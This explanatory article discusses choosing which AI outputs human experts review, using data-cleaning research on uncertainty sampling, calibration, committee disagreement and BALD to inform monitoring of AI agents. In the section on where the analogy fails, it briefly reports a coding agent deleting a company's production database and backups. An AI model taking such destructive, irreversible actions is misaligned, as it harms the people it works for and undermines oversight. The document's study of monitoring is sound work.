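# Choosing which AI outputs experts should review: what data cleaning with human reviewers teaches

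## What do data cleaning and AI oversight have in common?

Selective review means checking part of a system's output by hand and accepting the rest unread. Organisations that run AI systems depend on it because the systems produce text, code and decisions much faster than qualified people can read them. They have to set a review budget, which is the number of items or expert hours available for checking in a given period. They also need a selection rule, which is the procedure for choosing the items that people review.

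OpenAI uses one such arrangement to monitor its staff's coding agents, which are AI systems that run commands and edit files as well as write text. A checker model, which is a separate model that scores another system's outputs before any human sees them, reads the agents' sessions. In March, Tarre (2026) reported company figures in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* showing that about 1,000 of tens of millions of sessions over five months raised an alert of moderate severity. Those sessions went to members of two internal teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. Many came from tests in which OpenAI staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. The checker passed on at most about one session in 10,000.

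It is hardly practical for experts to review every output. OpenAI has written that monitoring an agent's actions by hand "almost certainly won't scale", and gives the example of a person trying to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

Database researchers have faced a similar shortage of reviewers for well over a decade. They have tested rules that prioritise items a model is unsure of, items several models disagree about, and items where the expected benefit of a review exceeds its cost. Whether their results apply to AI outputs depends on how similar the two problems are.

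### Dirty records and why they need experts

*Towards an End-to-End Human-Centric Data Cleaning Framework* (Rezig, Ouzzani et al., 2019) defines data cleaning as detecting and fixing errors in data. A dirty record is a database entry or label that contains an error. The literature uses two tests for errors. *Detecting Data Errors* (Abedjan, Chu et al., 2016) counts a value as an error if it differs from the true value. *Guided Data Repair* (Yakout, Elmagarmid et al., 2011) counts a record as dirty if it breaks a rule that clean data should obey, for instance that a given ZIP code belongs to a given city. The second test is more practical because a program can apply it without knowing the true values.

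The two tests can give different results. Abedjan and colleagues ran a set of error-detection tools on five real data sets, with between 0.1% and about 35% of cells wrong. The cleanest was a table of small-animal captures that scientists had recorded on paper and later typed into spreadsheets. Most of its errors were false values of the right kind and format. Together, the tools found 802 of its 1,394 errors and raised roughly seven false alarms for each error they found.

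Even when a rule exposes an error, it may not show how to fix it. Yakout and colleagues give the example of a customer called Joe, whose address is recorded as Bell Avenue, Fort Wayne, with the ZIP code 46391, which belongs to Westville. Changing the city to Westville removes the conflict, and so does changing the code to 46825, which is a Fort Wayne code. At most one of these changes gives Joe's real address. Many automatic methods pick the smaller edit, even if it is wrong, but somebody who knows the customer can tell which is correct.

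This is why cleaning calls for experts in the particular data. Rezig and colleagues would give more weight to an error in the sales figures if someone from the sales department reported it, and they doubt that anyone would trust an algorithm to change salaries. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (AbdElazim, Islam and Milani, 2026) describes how people still validate outputs, resolve ambiguous cases, choose between repairs and interpret a model's suggestions. Language models now do some of the cleaning, and the survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) covers methods that prompt a model to find and repair errors directly. But a model's repair is itself an AI output and may be wrong, so it also needs checking.

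The time needed for checking adds up quickly. One of the five data sets held addresses into which the firm BlackOak Analytics had introduced errors for testing. A person would have had to look at 982,000 flagged cells to confirm the data set's 382,928 detectable errors, which would take more than 2,700 hours at ten seconds a cell. Abedjan and colleagues note that enterprises often impose a "human budget" on a cleaning project for this reason, and that false alarms can use up the budget and cause the project to fail. Rezig and colleagues divide such a budget into the number of people available, the money and the time limit.

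### The cleaning loop

Most systems that ration expert time this way follow the same cycle. They score the items, send a batch to a person, apply that person's corrections, and then score what is left.

*ActiveClean* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the cycle with data that the news organisation ProPublica collected on corporate donations to medical researchers. A status field records whether the research protocol allowed each donation. Nearly 40,000 of the 250,000 records contained an inconsistency; Pfizer, for example, appeared under three names. An analyst wants a model that predicts which donations broke the rules. The system first trains one on the dirty data. It then draws 50 records, favouring those that are likely to be dirty and to affect the model. The analyst corrects names using a search engine and fixes wrong status values. The system updates the model and draws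 the next 50, and the analyst can stop after any round. A model trained on the raw records caught 66% of the disallowed donations, compared with 97% for one trained on fully cleaned records.

Yakout and colleagues' program suggests repairs to a database and groups them, so that a person can review all the records where it proposes "Michigan City" as the city in one sitting. It ranks the groups by how much cleaner each is likely to make the database, and the person confirms or rejects the suggestions in a group near the top.

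Rescoring after each batch matters because one correction can affect another. Suppose the program proposes a new ZIP code and a corrected spelling of "Fort Wayne" for the same record. If the user confirms the ZIP code and it belongs to Westville, the spelling suggestion is useless and the program must propose a different city. A learning algorithm can also use the user's answers to predict which of the remaining suggestions they would accept.

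Krishnan and colleagues show that correcting only some records and then retraining can make a model less accurate than it was before any cleaning, because the mixture of cleaned and uncleaned records creates trends that exist in neither part. To avoid this, ActiveClean starts with the model trained on the uncleaned data and updates it in small steps, using batches drawn with known probabilities, instead of retraining on the mixture.

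### Missing labels and wrong values

Active learning, a neighbouring field that is easy to confuse with data cleaning, also decides how to use limited expert time. It trains a model while choosing which examples a person should label next. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual version, in which the model starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It requests labels for the most informative items in the pool, retrains, and chooses again. The aim is to reduce labelling, which can be slow or require expertise. Marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, and marking the genes and diseases in a biology text often requires someone with a doctorate.

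Active learning deals with items that are known to lack labels, whereas data cleaning deals with existing values that may be wrong. Krishnan and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that active learning acquires new labels but does not handle mislabelled examples. They would expect active learning to match or beat their own system if missing labels were the only defect in the data.

Every query in active learning adds a label that the data set did not have, whereas a data cleaner who inspects a correct record changes nothing and learns only that the record was correct. Cleaning therefore requires an estimate of where the errors are, as well as where an answer would be informative.

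In AI oversight, as in data cleaning, the system has already produced the summary, diagnosis or piece of code, and the reviewer has to find out whether it is wrong. One can also treat this task as active learning, with "correct or incorrect" as the missing label. Yakout and colleagues do something close to this in their cleaning system, where the user's verdicts on suggested repairs train a model that then judges other suggestions. This framing is useful for training a better checker, but it can mislead when the purpose of the review is to catch bad outputs, because the verdict that would improve the checker most may be about a correct output.

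### A pool, a score, a budget and a reviewer

Data cleaning and AI oversight both involve scoring a pool of items and having people review some of them. The items might be donation records or coding sessions, and the scores come from a set of database rules or a checker model. A budget limits how many items reviewers can see and decide about.

*BatteryLake* (2026), which describes an AI pipeline for gathering data on how batteries age, writes the arrangement down compactly. Each decision by the pipeline carries a confidence *c*. The operator sets a threshold τ; the pipeline accepts every decision with *c* ≥ τ and sends the rest to a person, who confirms or edits them. Let cov(τ) be the fraction accepted automatically and risk(τ) the error rate within that fraction. If the reviewer is always right, then

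remaining error rate = risk(τ) × cov(τ)

and the human effort is proportional to 1 − cov(τ). To take invented numbers, suppose that the pipeline makes 10,000 decisions and a certain threshold accepts 80% of them, of which 3% are wrong. The reviewer gets 2,000 decisions, and 240 errors, or 2.4% of the total, slip through. Raising the threshold sends more decisions to the reviewer, and it lowers the number of errors that remain provided that some of those extra decisions are wrong. The operator can plot the whole curve and choose the cheapest point that meets a target. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the decision concerns a battery or a line of code. It does depend on the reviewer being right.

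In some projects, data cleaning and AI oversight are the same task. FOLIO and MALLS are data sets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a notation in which a computer can test whether one statement follows from others. The language model GPT-4 wrote the MALLS pairs. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers with training in logic check 100 MALLS pairs from a portion that the data set's makers had described as human-checked. The reviewers found 42 incorrect translations in that sample and 117 among 275 in FOLIO.

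Brunello and colleagues then tried a guided procedure in which a language model judges each translation and rewrites the ones it rejects, and people review the most suspicious cases. FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of the entries, whereas unguided review would have needed more than 76%. For MALLS, about 5% was enough. Good selection can't explain all of this reduction in review. Correcting 5% of the entries can raise accuracy from 58% to 63% at most, so most of the improvement in MALLS must have come from the model's rewriting. A project that used a model only to choose what people review should expect a smaller reduction.

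### Where the likeness may fail

A wrong address causes harm when somebody uses it, so there is often time to fix it first, but an AI agent may act on its own error immediately. On April 24, 2026, according to the founder of the software company PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Ranking finished outputs for expert review could not have prevented it.

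Such actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, or actions that agents take through other software, by customers of its Claude models. Claude classified the calls and judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8%, still about 8,000 calls, were irreversible. Approving each step in advance would catch these in principle, but people tend to give up the practice. In Anthropic's coding product, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it.

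How many items a selection rule can compare depends on when it has to choose. Settles distinguishes choosing from a pool, where the system ranks the whole collection before picking, from choosing in a stream, where it must decide about each item as it arrives. Most data cleaning research works with a pool. A rule that has to stop irreversible actions works in a stream, so it must decide whether to use part of the review budget on each action without information about what will come next.

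The right answer may also be open to dispute, whereas cleaning research largely assumes that one exists. Krishnan and colleagues assume that each dirty record has a unique clean version, unless the analyst removes the record. Sometimes a convention guarantees this. In the purchasing records of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the data sets in *Detecting Data Errors*, "Street" counts as an error because the postal standard prescribes "ST". Many AI outputs have no such standard. For example, "every reviewer checked a record" can mean that they all checked the same record or that each checked at least one, possibly different, record, and the two readings translate differently into logic. Brunello and colleagues judged 51 of their 100 MALLS sentences ambiguous in this sense, with more than one defensible translation. Their two reviewers at first disagreed about whether the existing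 translation was correct in 7% of the MALLS cases and 9.1% of the FOLIO cases, and settled these by discussion. Disagreement could well be more common with legal advice or medical summaries, since one might expect formal logic to leave the least room for argument. An error rate then depends partly on who does the reviewing.

Finally, in AI oversight the source of the errors may adapt to the review process. In the address table of Yakout and colleagues, records from a source labelled H2 usually have the wrong city and the right ZIP code. A learning algorithm can exploit that pattern for as long as it lasts, and a data-entry clerk has little reason to change it in response to the cleaning software. But an AI developer may train the next version of a system on the reviewers' corrections or the checker's scores. The remaining errors may then be the ones that the selection rule doesn't send to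 reviewers.

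## Does an AI system's uncertainty show reviewers where its errors are?

Uncertainty sampling, which selects the items on which a single model's confidence is lowest, is probably the simplest selection rule a review team could adopt. Researchers developed it for active learning, to train a classifier with few labels. A team that uses it to catch bad outputs must also assume that the model's confidence tends to be low when its output is wrong. That assumption holds fairly well for some models and tasks and hardly at all for others.

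### Three scores

Suppose a model chooses among several possible answers and gives each a probability pᵢ, where p₁ is the highest and p₂ the next highest. There are three standard scores:

least confidence = 1 − p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Reviewers get the items with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. If there are only two possible answers, all three scores put the items in the same order. With three answers they can conflict, as they do here (using natural logarithms):

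| | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Item B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Least confidence and entropy send item A to the reviewer. Margin sends item B, where two answers are almost tied.

Least confidence is the best-justified measure for catching errors. If the probabilities are accurate, 1 − p₁ is the chance that the model's chosen answer is wrong, which is 60% for A and 50% for B. Margin makes more sense in training, where a label for B might teach the classifier to tell its two leading answers apart. Entropy ranks A and B in the same order as least confidence, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. It is higher for 0.55/0.225/0.225 than for 0.50/0.50/0, although the chosen answer is less likely to be wrong in the first case.

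### Reading uncertainty from a language model

A language model doesn't pick from a short list. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it produced gives a probability for the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores whatever their quality. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and 200 such tokens give about 0.00004. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This gives a typical probability per token. Even then, the model splits probability between "Paris" and "It was Paris", although they mean the same.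 The score therefore mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes.

A yes/no question avoids much of this. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, have the model produce an answer and then ask it whether that answer is correct. They read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and compute

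confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

An even simpler method is to ask the model for its stated confidence, which it writes as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase such as "very high".

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a separate model judges that each implies the other. The program then applies the entropy formula to the groups' shares of the answers. If six of ten answers to a question about a date mean 1912, three mean 1913 and one means 1921, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten mean 1912, it is zero, even if their wording differs. Some versions weight the groups by the model's own probabilities instead of counting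 answers.

| Signal | Access it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost none |
| Yes/no self-check | The model's output probabilities | One very short call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or one more call |
| Semantic entropy | Text only if it counts answers; otherwise probabilities too | Several full answers, plus comparisons between them |

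Access requirements rule out many uncertainty signals in practice. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on AI agents, but could use only models with public weights because the closed models did not supply the necessary token probabilities. Semantic entropy is practical for a one-line answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and the study ran each task eight times to compute it. Semantic entropy usually did worse than asking the agent for its confidence. On one set of web-research questions, stated confidence scored 0.90 and 0.92 for two models at separating right from wrong answers, while semantic entropy scored 0.84 for both. Semantic entropy did slightly better on a set of expert-level exam questions.

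### Ranking and calibration

Those scores are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. It measures only how well confidence ranks the outputs.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

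ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

When reviewers can check a fixed number of outputs, confidence scores only need to rank the outputs well. If reviewers can check 200 a day, they take the 200 with the lowest confidence, and adding ten points to every score would not change the list. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for choosing outputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every output and is right 70% of the time, so choosing by confidence is no better than choosing at random.

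Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a model with the opposite combination. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, and estimate its chance on each before trying. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%), for an ECE of 0.51. The AUROC was still 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes the AUROC is a rough figure, but the estimates were clearly more useful for ranking the problems than as probabilities of success.

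A rule based on expected loss would have missed failures here. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $20 and an unnoticed failure costs $100, so review is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. Eight problems had estimated chances of success in the eighties, averaging 82.5%. That implies a 17.5% chance of failure, so the rule would have skipped review, but the model failed on five of the eight.

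Data cleaning systems run into the same difficulty when they combine a model's probabilities with other evidence. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) presents a method for choosing between labelling a new item and getting another label for an old one. For new items, the method favours those with the least confident predictions. For old items, it averages the classifier's probabilities with the labels people have already given, so an inflated probability would outweigh those labels. Before each round, Goh and Mueller therefore apply temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They choose the constant that best fits the existing labels. In their experiments, this improved several active learning methods.

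Calibration can matter even for a fixed budget when one review queue contains work from several models. *AgentTime* (2026) compared coding agents' predictions of their own scores with the results of hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, predicting results in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than ten points. If a team reviewed both models' work in order of raw confidence, lowest first, it would spend much of its budget on good work by Opus 5 and leave failures by GPT-5.6 Sol unread.

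Developers seldom publish the calibration figures a team would need to correct for this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none reported calibration. Independent tests find large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A team therefore usually has to measure calibration itself, on its own kind of work.

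### Evidence from short answers

Uncertainty identifies errors best on short questions with definite answers. Xie and colleagues tested five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on seven tasks that included news classification, school arithmetic and trivia. AUROC averaged over the tasks ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 75% to 81% of the time.

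They also tested how much such a ranking helps when checking is limited. Their experiment involved looking up documents before answering trivia questions, but the same logic applies to choosing which outputs experts review. Looking up documents for every question raised the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model by 17.8 points. Doing so only for the quarter of questions where the model was least confident raised it by 9.1 points, roughly double the gain of about 4.4 points expected from a random quarter.

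The same signals can fail on a different task. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods, including token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy, on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. On trivia, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.72. On school arithmetic, where the model had to answer without writing out its working, all 16 scored between 0.35 and 0.55, a failure that testing on trivia would not have revealed.

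Stated confidence has a further weakness in some of the strongest models, which give nearly the same number every time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. If most outputs are nearly tied and experts can review only a tenth of them, the choice of which to review is largely arbitrary. Fable 5's ratings varied more and were better calibrated.

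### Long answers and agents

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, and reviewers need to know which to check. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that, for many models, confidence distinguished correct from incorrect individual facts with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence separated good lines from bad ones much better. It may therefore make more sense to use confidence scores to choose passages and have the reviewer check everything in them.

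An agent's uncertainty is a better guide to its errors at the end of a task than partway through. Li and colleagues ran five open models on three sets of difficult research questions and had them report confidence at every step. At the end of a task, the average AUROC was 0.85, about as high as the best results on short answers. Halfway through, no signal scored above 0.60. An early measurement often refers to a line of search that the agent later drops, and on the hardest web-browsing set, agents changed their line of search in at least 87% of runs. Reviewers can still use a final measurement to stop a bad report from reaching a client, but it comes too late to prevent an action like the database deletion at PocketOS.

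Confidence scores with a good AUROC can still miss many errors. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, 62% of runs failed. Flagging every run with final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. If those averages applied to 1,000 runs, a team would review about 535 and find 471 of the 620 failures. Of the 465 runs it accepted without review, 149, or nearly a third, would be wrong. With the threshold at 80%, the team would review only about 300 runs, but almost half of the rest would be wrong.

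Results for coding agents differ sharply. Li and colleagues got final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 from three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.51 to 0.58 on 100 harder software tasks. Kaddour and colleagues used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and had a second agent built on the same model estimate whether each finished piece of code was right. These agents predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

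The difference may be partly due to what the agents could see. An agent on TerminalBench runs commands and reads the results before it reports its confidence, whereas the second agents in the work by Kaddour and colleagues could read the code but not test it. They seem to have judged largely by whether the code looked plausible. The GPT and Claude agents ranked the tasks slightly better before any code existed, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

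Asking the agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, a patch was supposed to add an identifier to a site's search results. An agent that simply reviewed the patch gave it an 85% chance of being right. An agent told to find problems noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Across all tasks, this prompt raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, at roughly twice the cost. It did not improve the ranking of GPT's work and only lowered GPT's estimates across the board. Kaddour and colleagues could correct those estimates more cheaply by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual success, which brought the ECE down to 0.01. This correction makes the probabilities match actual success rates more closely but does not change the order of the items, so reviewers with a fixed budget would see the same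 outputs.

Some uncertainty signals detect AI agents' failures no better than chance. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) tested two signals on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The probability of the agent's text had AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.30, so failed runs tended to get higher probabilities than successful ones. Reviewing the least probable runs would have found fewer failures than reviewing runs at random.

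Combining scores for individual steps into a good score for the whole task is also hard. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and the agent reports exactly that. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. If they always occur together, it succeeds 95% of the time. The step scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally and find that step errors depend on one another in real runs. In their tests on four models, an agent's own confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

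### How post-training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its probabilities are often well calibrated. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by almost five points. Most of the increase in ECE came from the training itself, and a little came from the chat format in which people normally use the models.

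Xie and colleagues attribute the change to what each kind of training rewards. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, shifts probability towards the best-scoring answer even if it is only slightly better than the others. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence.

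Reinforcement learning may harm a model's calibration more than its ranking of outputs by confidence. Xie and colleagues gave further training to a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning left its AUROC at 0.81. Training it to imitate correct answers, many of them its own, raised AUROC to 0.88 and cut ECE from 0.16 to 0.03. Before the imitation training, most of the model's confidences were near 0 or 1. The program looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold, and raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. Reviewers working with such a model could not use a threshold to select, say, half of the outputs for review.

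A checking program can also get more realistic confidence numbers, without any training, by presenting each output to the model as somebody else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how they asked.

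### Errors made with high confidence

Uncertainty sampling sends reviewers the least confident outputs first, so they reach a confident error only after checking every output with lower confidence. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them are wrong, and 200 of those errors are among the 3,000 most confident outputs. Reviewers would find none of those 200 errors in their first 7,000 reviews. To find them all, they would have to go through the remaining 3,000 outputs. They would average fewer than seven errors per 100 outputs there, compared with ten in a random sample of all 10,000.

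Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors with high confidence. When its confidence is 99%, it is wrong about one time in 100, so a million such outputs contain about 10,000 errors. Overconfidence adds to that number. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

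A model can be confidently wrong even on questions it is able to answer correctly, so filling gaps in what it has learned may not prevent these errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked them again in a slightly different setting, for instance as a child wanting help with a school project, and some of the answers were wrong. They measured confidence by token probability, by the gap between the two likeliest tokens and by semantic entropy, and for each measure chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had confidence above the threshold. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion, and models that had been through post-training made such errors with even higher confidence. *HACK* (2025) also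 found such errors in larger and instruction-trained models.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports an extreme case, a test of a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The program scores risk instead of uncertainty, but it applies a threshold in the same way. The test used 125 actions, many deliberately difficult, such as a disguised deletion command. To stop every dangerous action, the program also had to send almost all the safe ones to a person. The set is small, one person labeled it, and ordinary work would contain more easy cases. Still, if every dangerous action must be stopped, a single one with a very low score is enough to force review of almost everything.

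Asking the same model again may not expose a confident error either. If all ten answers to a question give the same wrong date, their semantic entropy is zero. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors recurred between their two settings much more than chance would predict. For one Llama model, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for same-sized random sets of its errors. If a different model doesn't make the same error, comparing the two models' answers would reveal it.

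## What does disagreement between models add?

Disagreement-based querying selects the items on which several models or reviewers give different answers. Active learning researchers have used it since 1992 to decide which examples a person should label. It can also expose errors in AI outputs, including errors a model makes with confidence. It misses errors that all the models make, and language models share many of these.

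### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the original method, query by committee, in 1992. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, extended it to classifiers that output probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build several models that all fit the labels collected so far but differ from one another.
2. Have each model classify every candidate item, which counts as its vote.
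3. Score each item by how evenly the votes split.
4. Ask a person to label the most divided items, then rebuild the models and repeat.

Identical models would never disagree, so the first step must produce models that differ. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan draw each model's parameters at random from the values that are plausible given the labelled data. Where there are many labels, the plausible range is narrow and the models agree. Yakout and colleagues use a random forest in their database-repair system, which is a set of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the user's past answers.

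The usual score is vote entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the shares of the votes:

vote entropy = −Σ (V_c / k) log (V_c / k)

Here k is the number of models and V_c is the number that vote for label c. Yakout and colleagues give an example with five trees that predict how a user will respond to a suggested repair. Three trees predict "confirm", one predicts "reject" and one predicts "retain", meaning that the user will keep the existing value. With three possible labels, they take logarithms to base 3:

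−(3/5) log₃(3/5) − (1/5) log₃(1/5) − (1/5) log₃(1/5) ≈ 0.86

A second suggestion, with one vote for "confirm" and four for "reject", scores about 0.46, so the user sees the first suggestion earlier. A suggestion with a unanimous vote scores zero.

The simplest committee has two members, and a person labels an item whenever the two disagree. Under certain assumptions, this method needs exponentially fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy, because each answer tends to rule out about half of the remaining plausible models. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan tested committees on tagging English words as nouns, verbs and so on. The two-member version did very well, and it has no settings to tune.

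### BALD and ambiguous items

Some uncertainty would remain no matter how many labels the models were trained on. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate this with a machine that flips coins of different colours and a committee of four models that predicts heads or tails. For red coins, the models put the chance of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. All four predict heads, so the vote entropy is zero, even though each model's estimate implies that it will be wrong at least 40% of the time. More red flips would probably not change the prediction. For blue coins, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the vote splits evenly, and more flips could show which side is more likely.

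Vote entropy ignores how strongly the models hold their views, however. The four models hardly differ about the blue coin, yet it gets the maximum score. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a measure that uses the full probabilities. They called it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It scores how much an item's label would be expected to tell us about the model's parameters:

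BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is entropy, and the averages run over all the plausible settings of the parameters. The first term measures total uncertainty about the label. The second measures how much of that uncertainty would be left if we knew which setting was right. In the following invented example, there are two equally plausible models, and entropy is in bits (logarithms to base 2):

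| | Model 1's probability of "correct" | Model 2's probability of "correct" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disputed item | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The average prediction is 50% for both items, so uncertainty sampling would give them the same priority. BALD gives the ambiguous one no priority because both models assign each answer a 50% probability, so neither answer would be evidence for one model over the other. On the same scale, the blue coin scores less than 0.01.

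Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other selection methods. One artificial data set had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Total entropy and a vote-counting committee both did poorly there because they kept selecting points whose labels could provide little information. Across all the classification tests, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to come close to the accuracy achievable by labelling everything.

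This is a sensible way for a team training a checker model to avoid wasting expert time on outputs with no clear right answer, such as many of the MALLS translations. But an organisation might want an expert to read an ambiguous output before anyone relied on it. Whether BALD is good at finding wrong labels is a separate question.

### ActiveLab: human labels as votes

These methods treat the person's answer as correct. ActiveLab, the method by Goh and Mueller that chooses between labelling new items and relabelling old ones, instead treats each human label as another vote that could be wrong. An item's score is a weighted average of estimates of the probability that its current consensus label is right:

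score = (w_M p_M + w_A / K + Σ w_j p_j) / (w_M + w_A + Σ w_j)

The items with the lowest scores get another label. Here p_M is the classifier's probability for the consensus label, K is the number of classes and p_j is the estimate from annotator j's label. If typical annotators match the consensus 80% of the time, p_j is 0.8 when annotator j chose the consensus label. When annotator j chose a different label, the remaining 0.2 is divided among the other K − 1 classes. Annotators who agree more often with other annotators get more weight, and so does a classifier that agrees more often with the consensus.

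The term w_A / K acts like an extra annotator who has average weight and guesses at random. It lowers the score a lot when an item has one label and very little when it has ten. ActiveLab therefore prioritises items with few labels, and it does not keep requesting labels for an item that many annotators have already disagreed about. For an item with no labels, the score uses only the classifier's top probability and the w_A / K term.

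Suppose there are two classes, all weights are equal and annotators match the consensus 80% of the time. Then some typical scores are:

| Item | Classifier's probability for the current label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One human label, classifier disagrees | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| No human label yet | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One human label, classifier agrees | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Three matching human labels, classifier agrees | 0.90 | 0.76 |

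The item on which the person and the classifier disagree comes first, ahead of an item that nobody has labelled.

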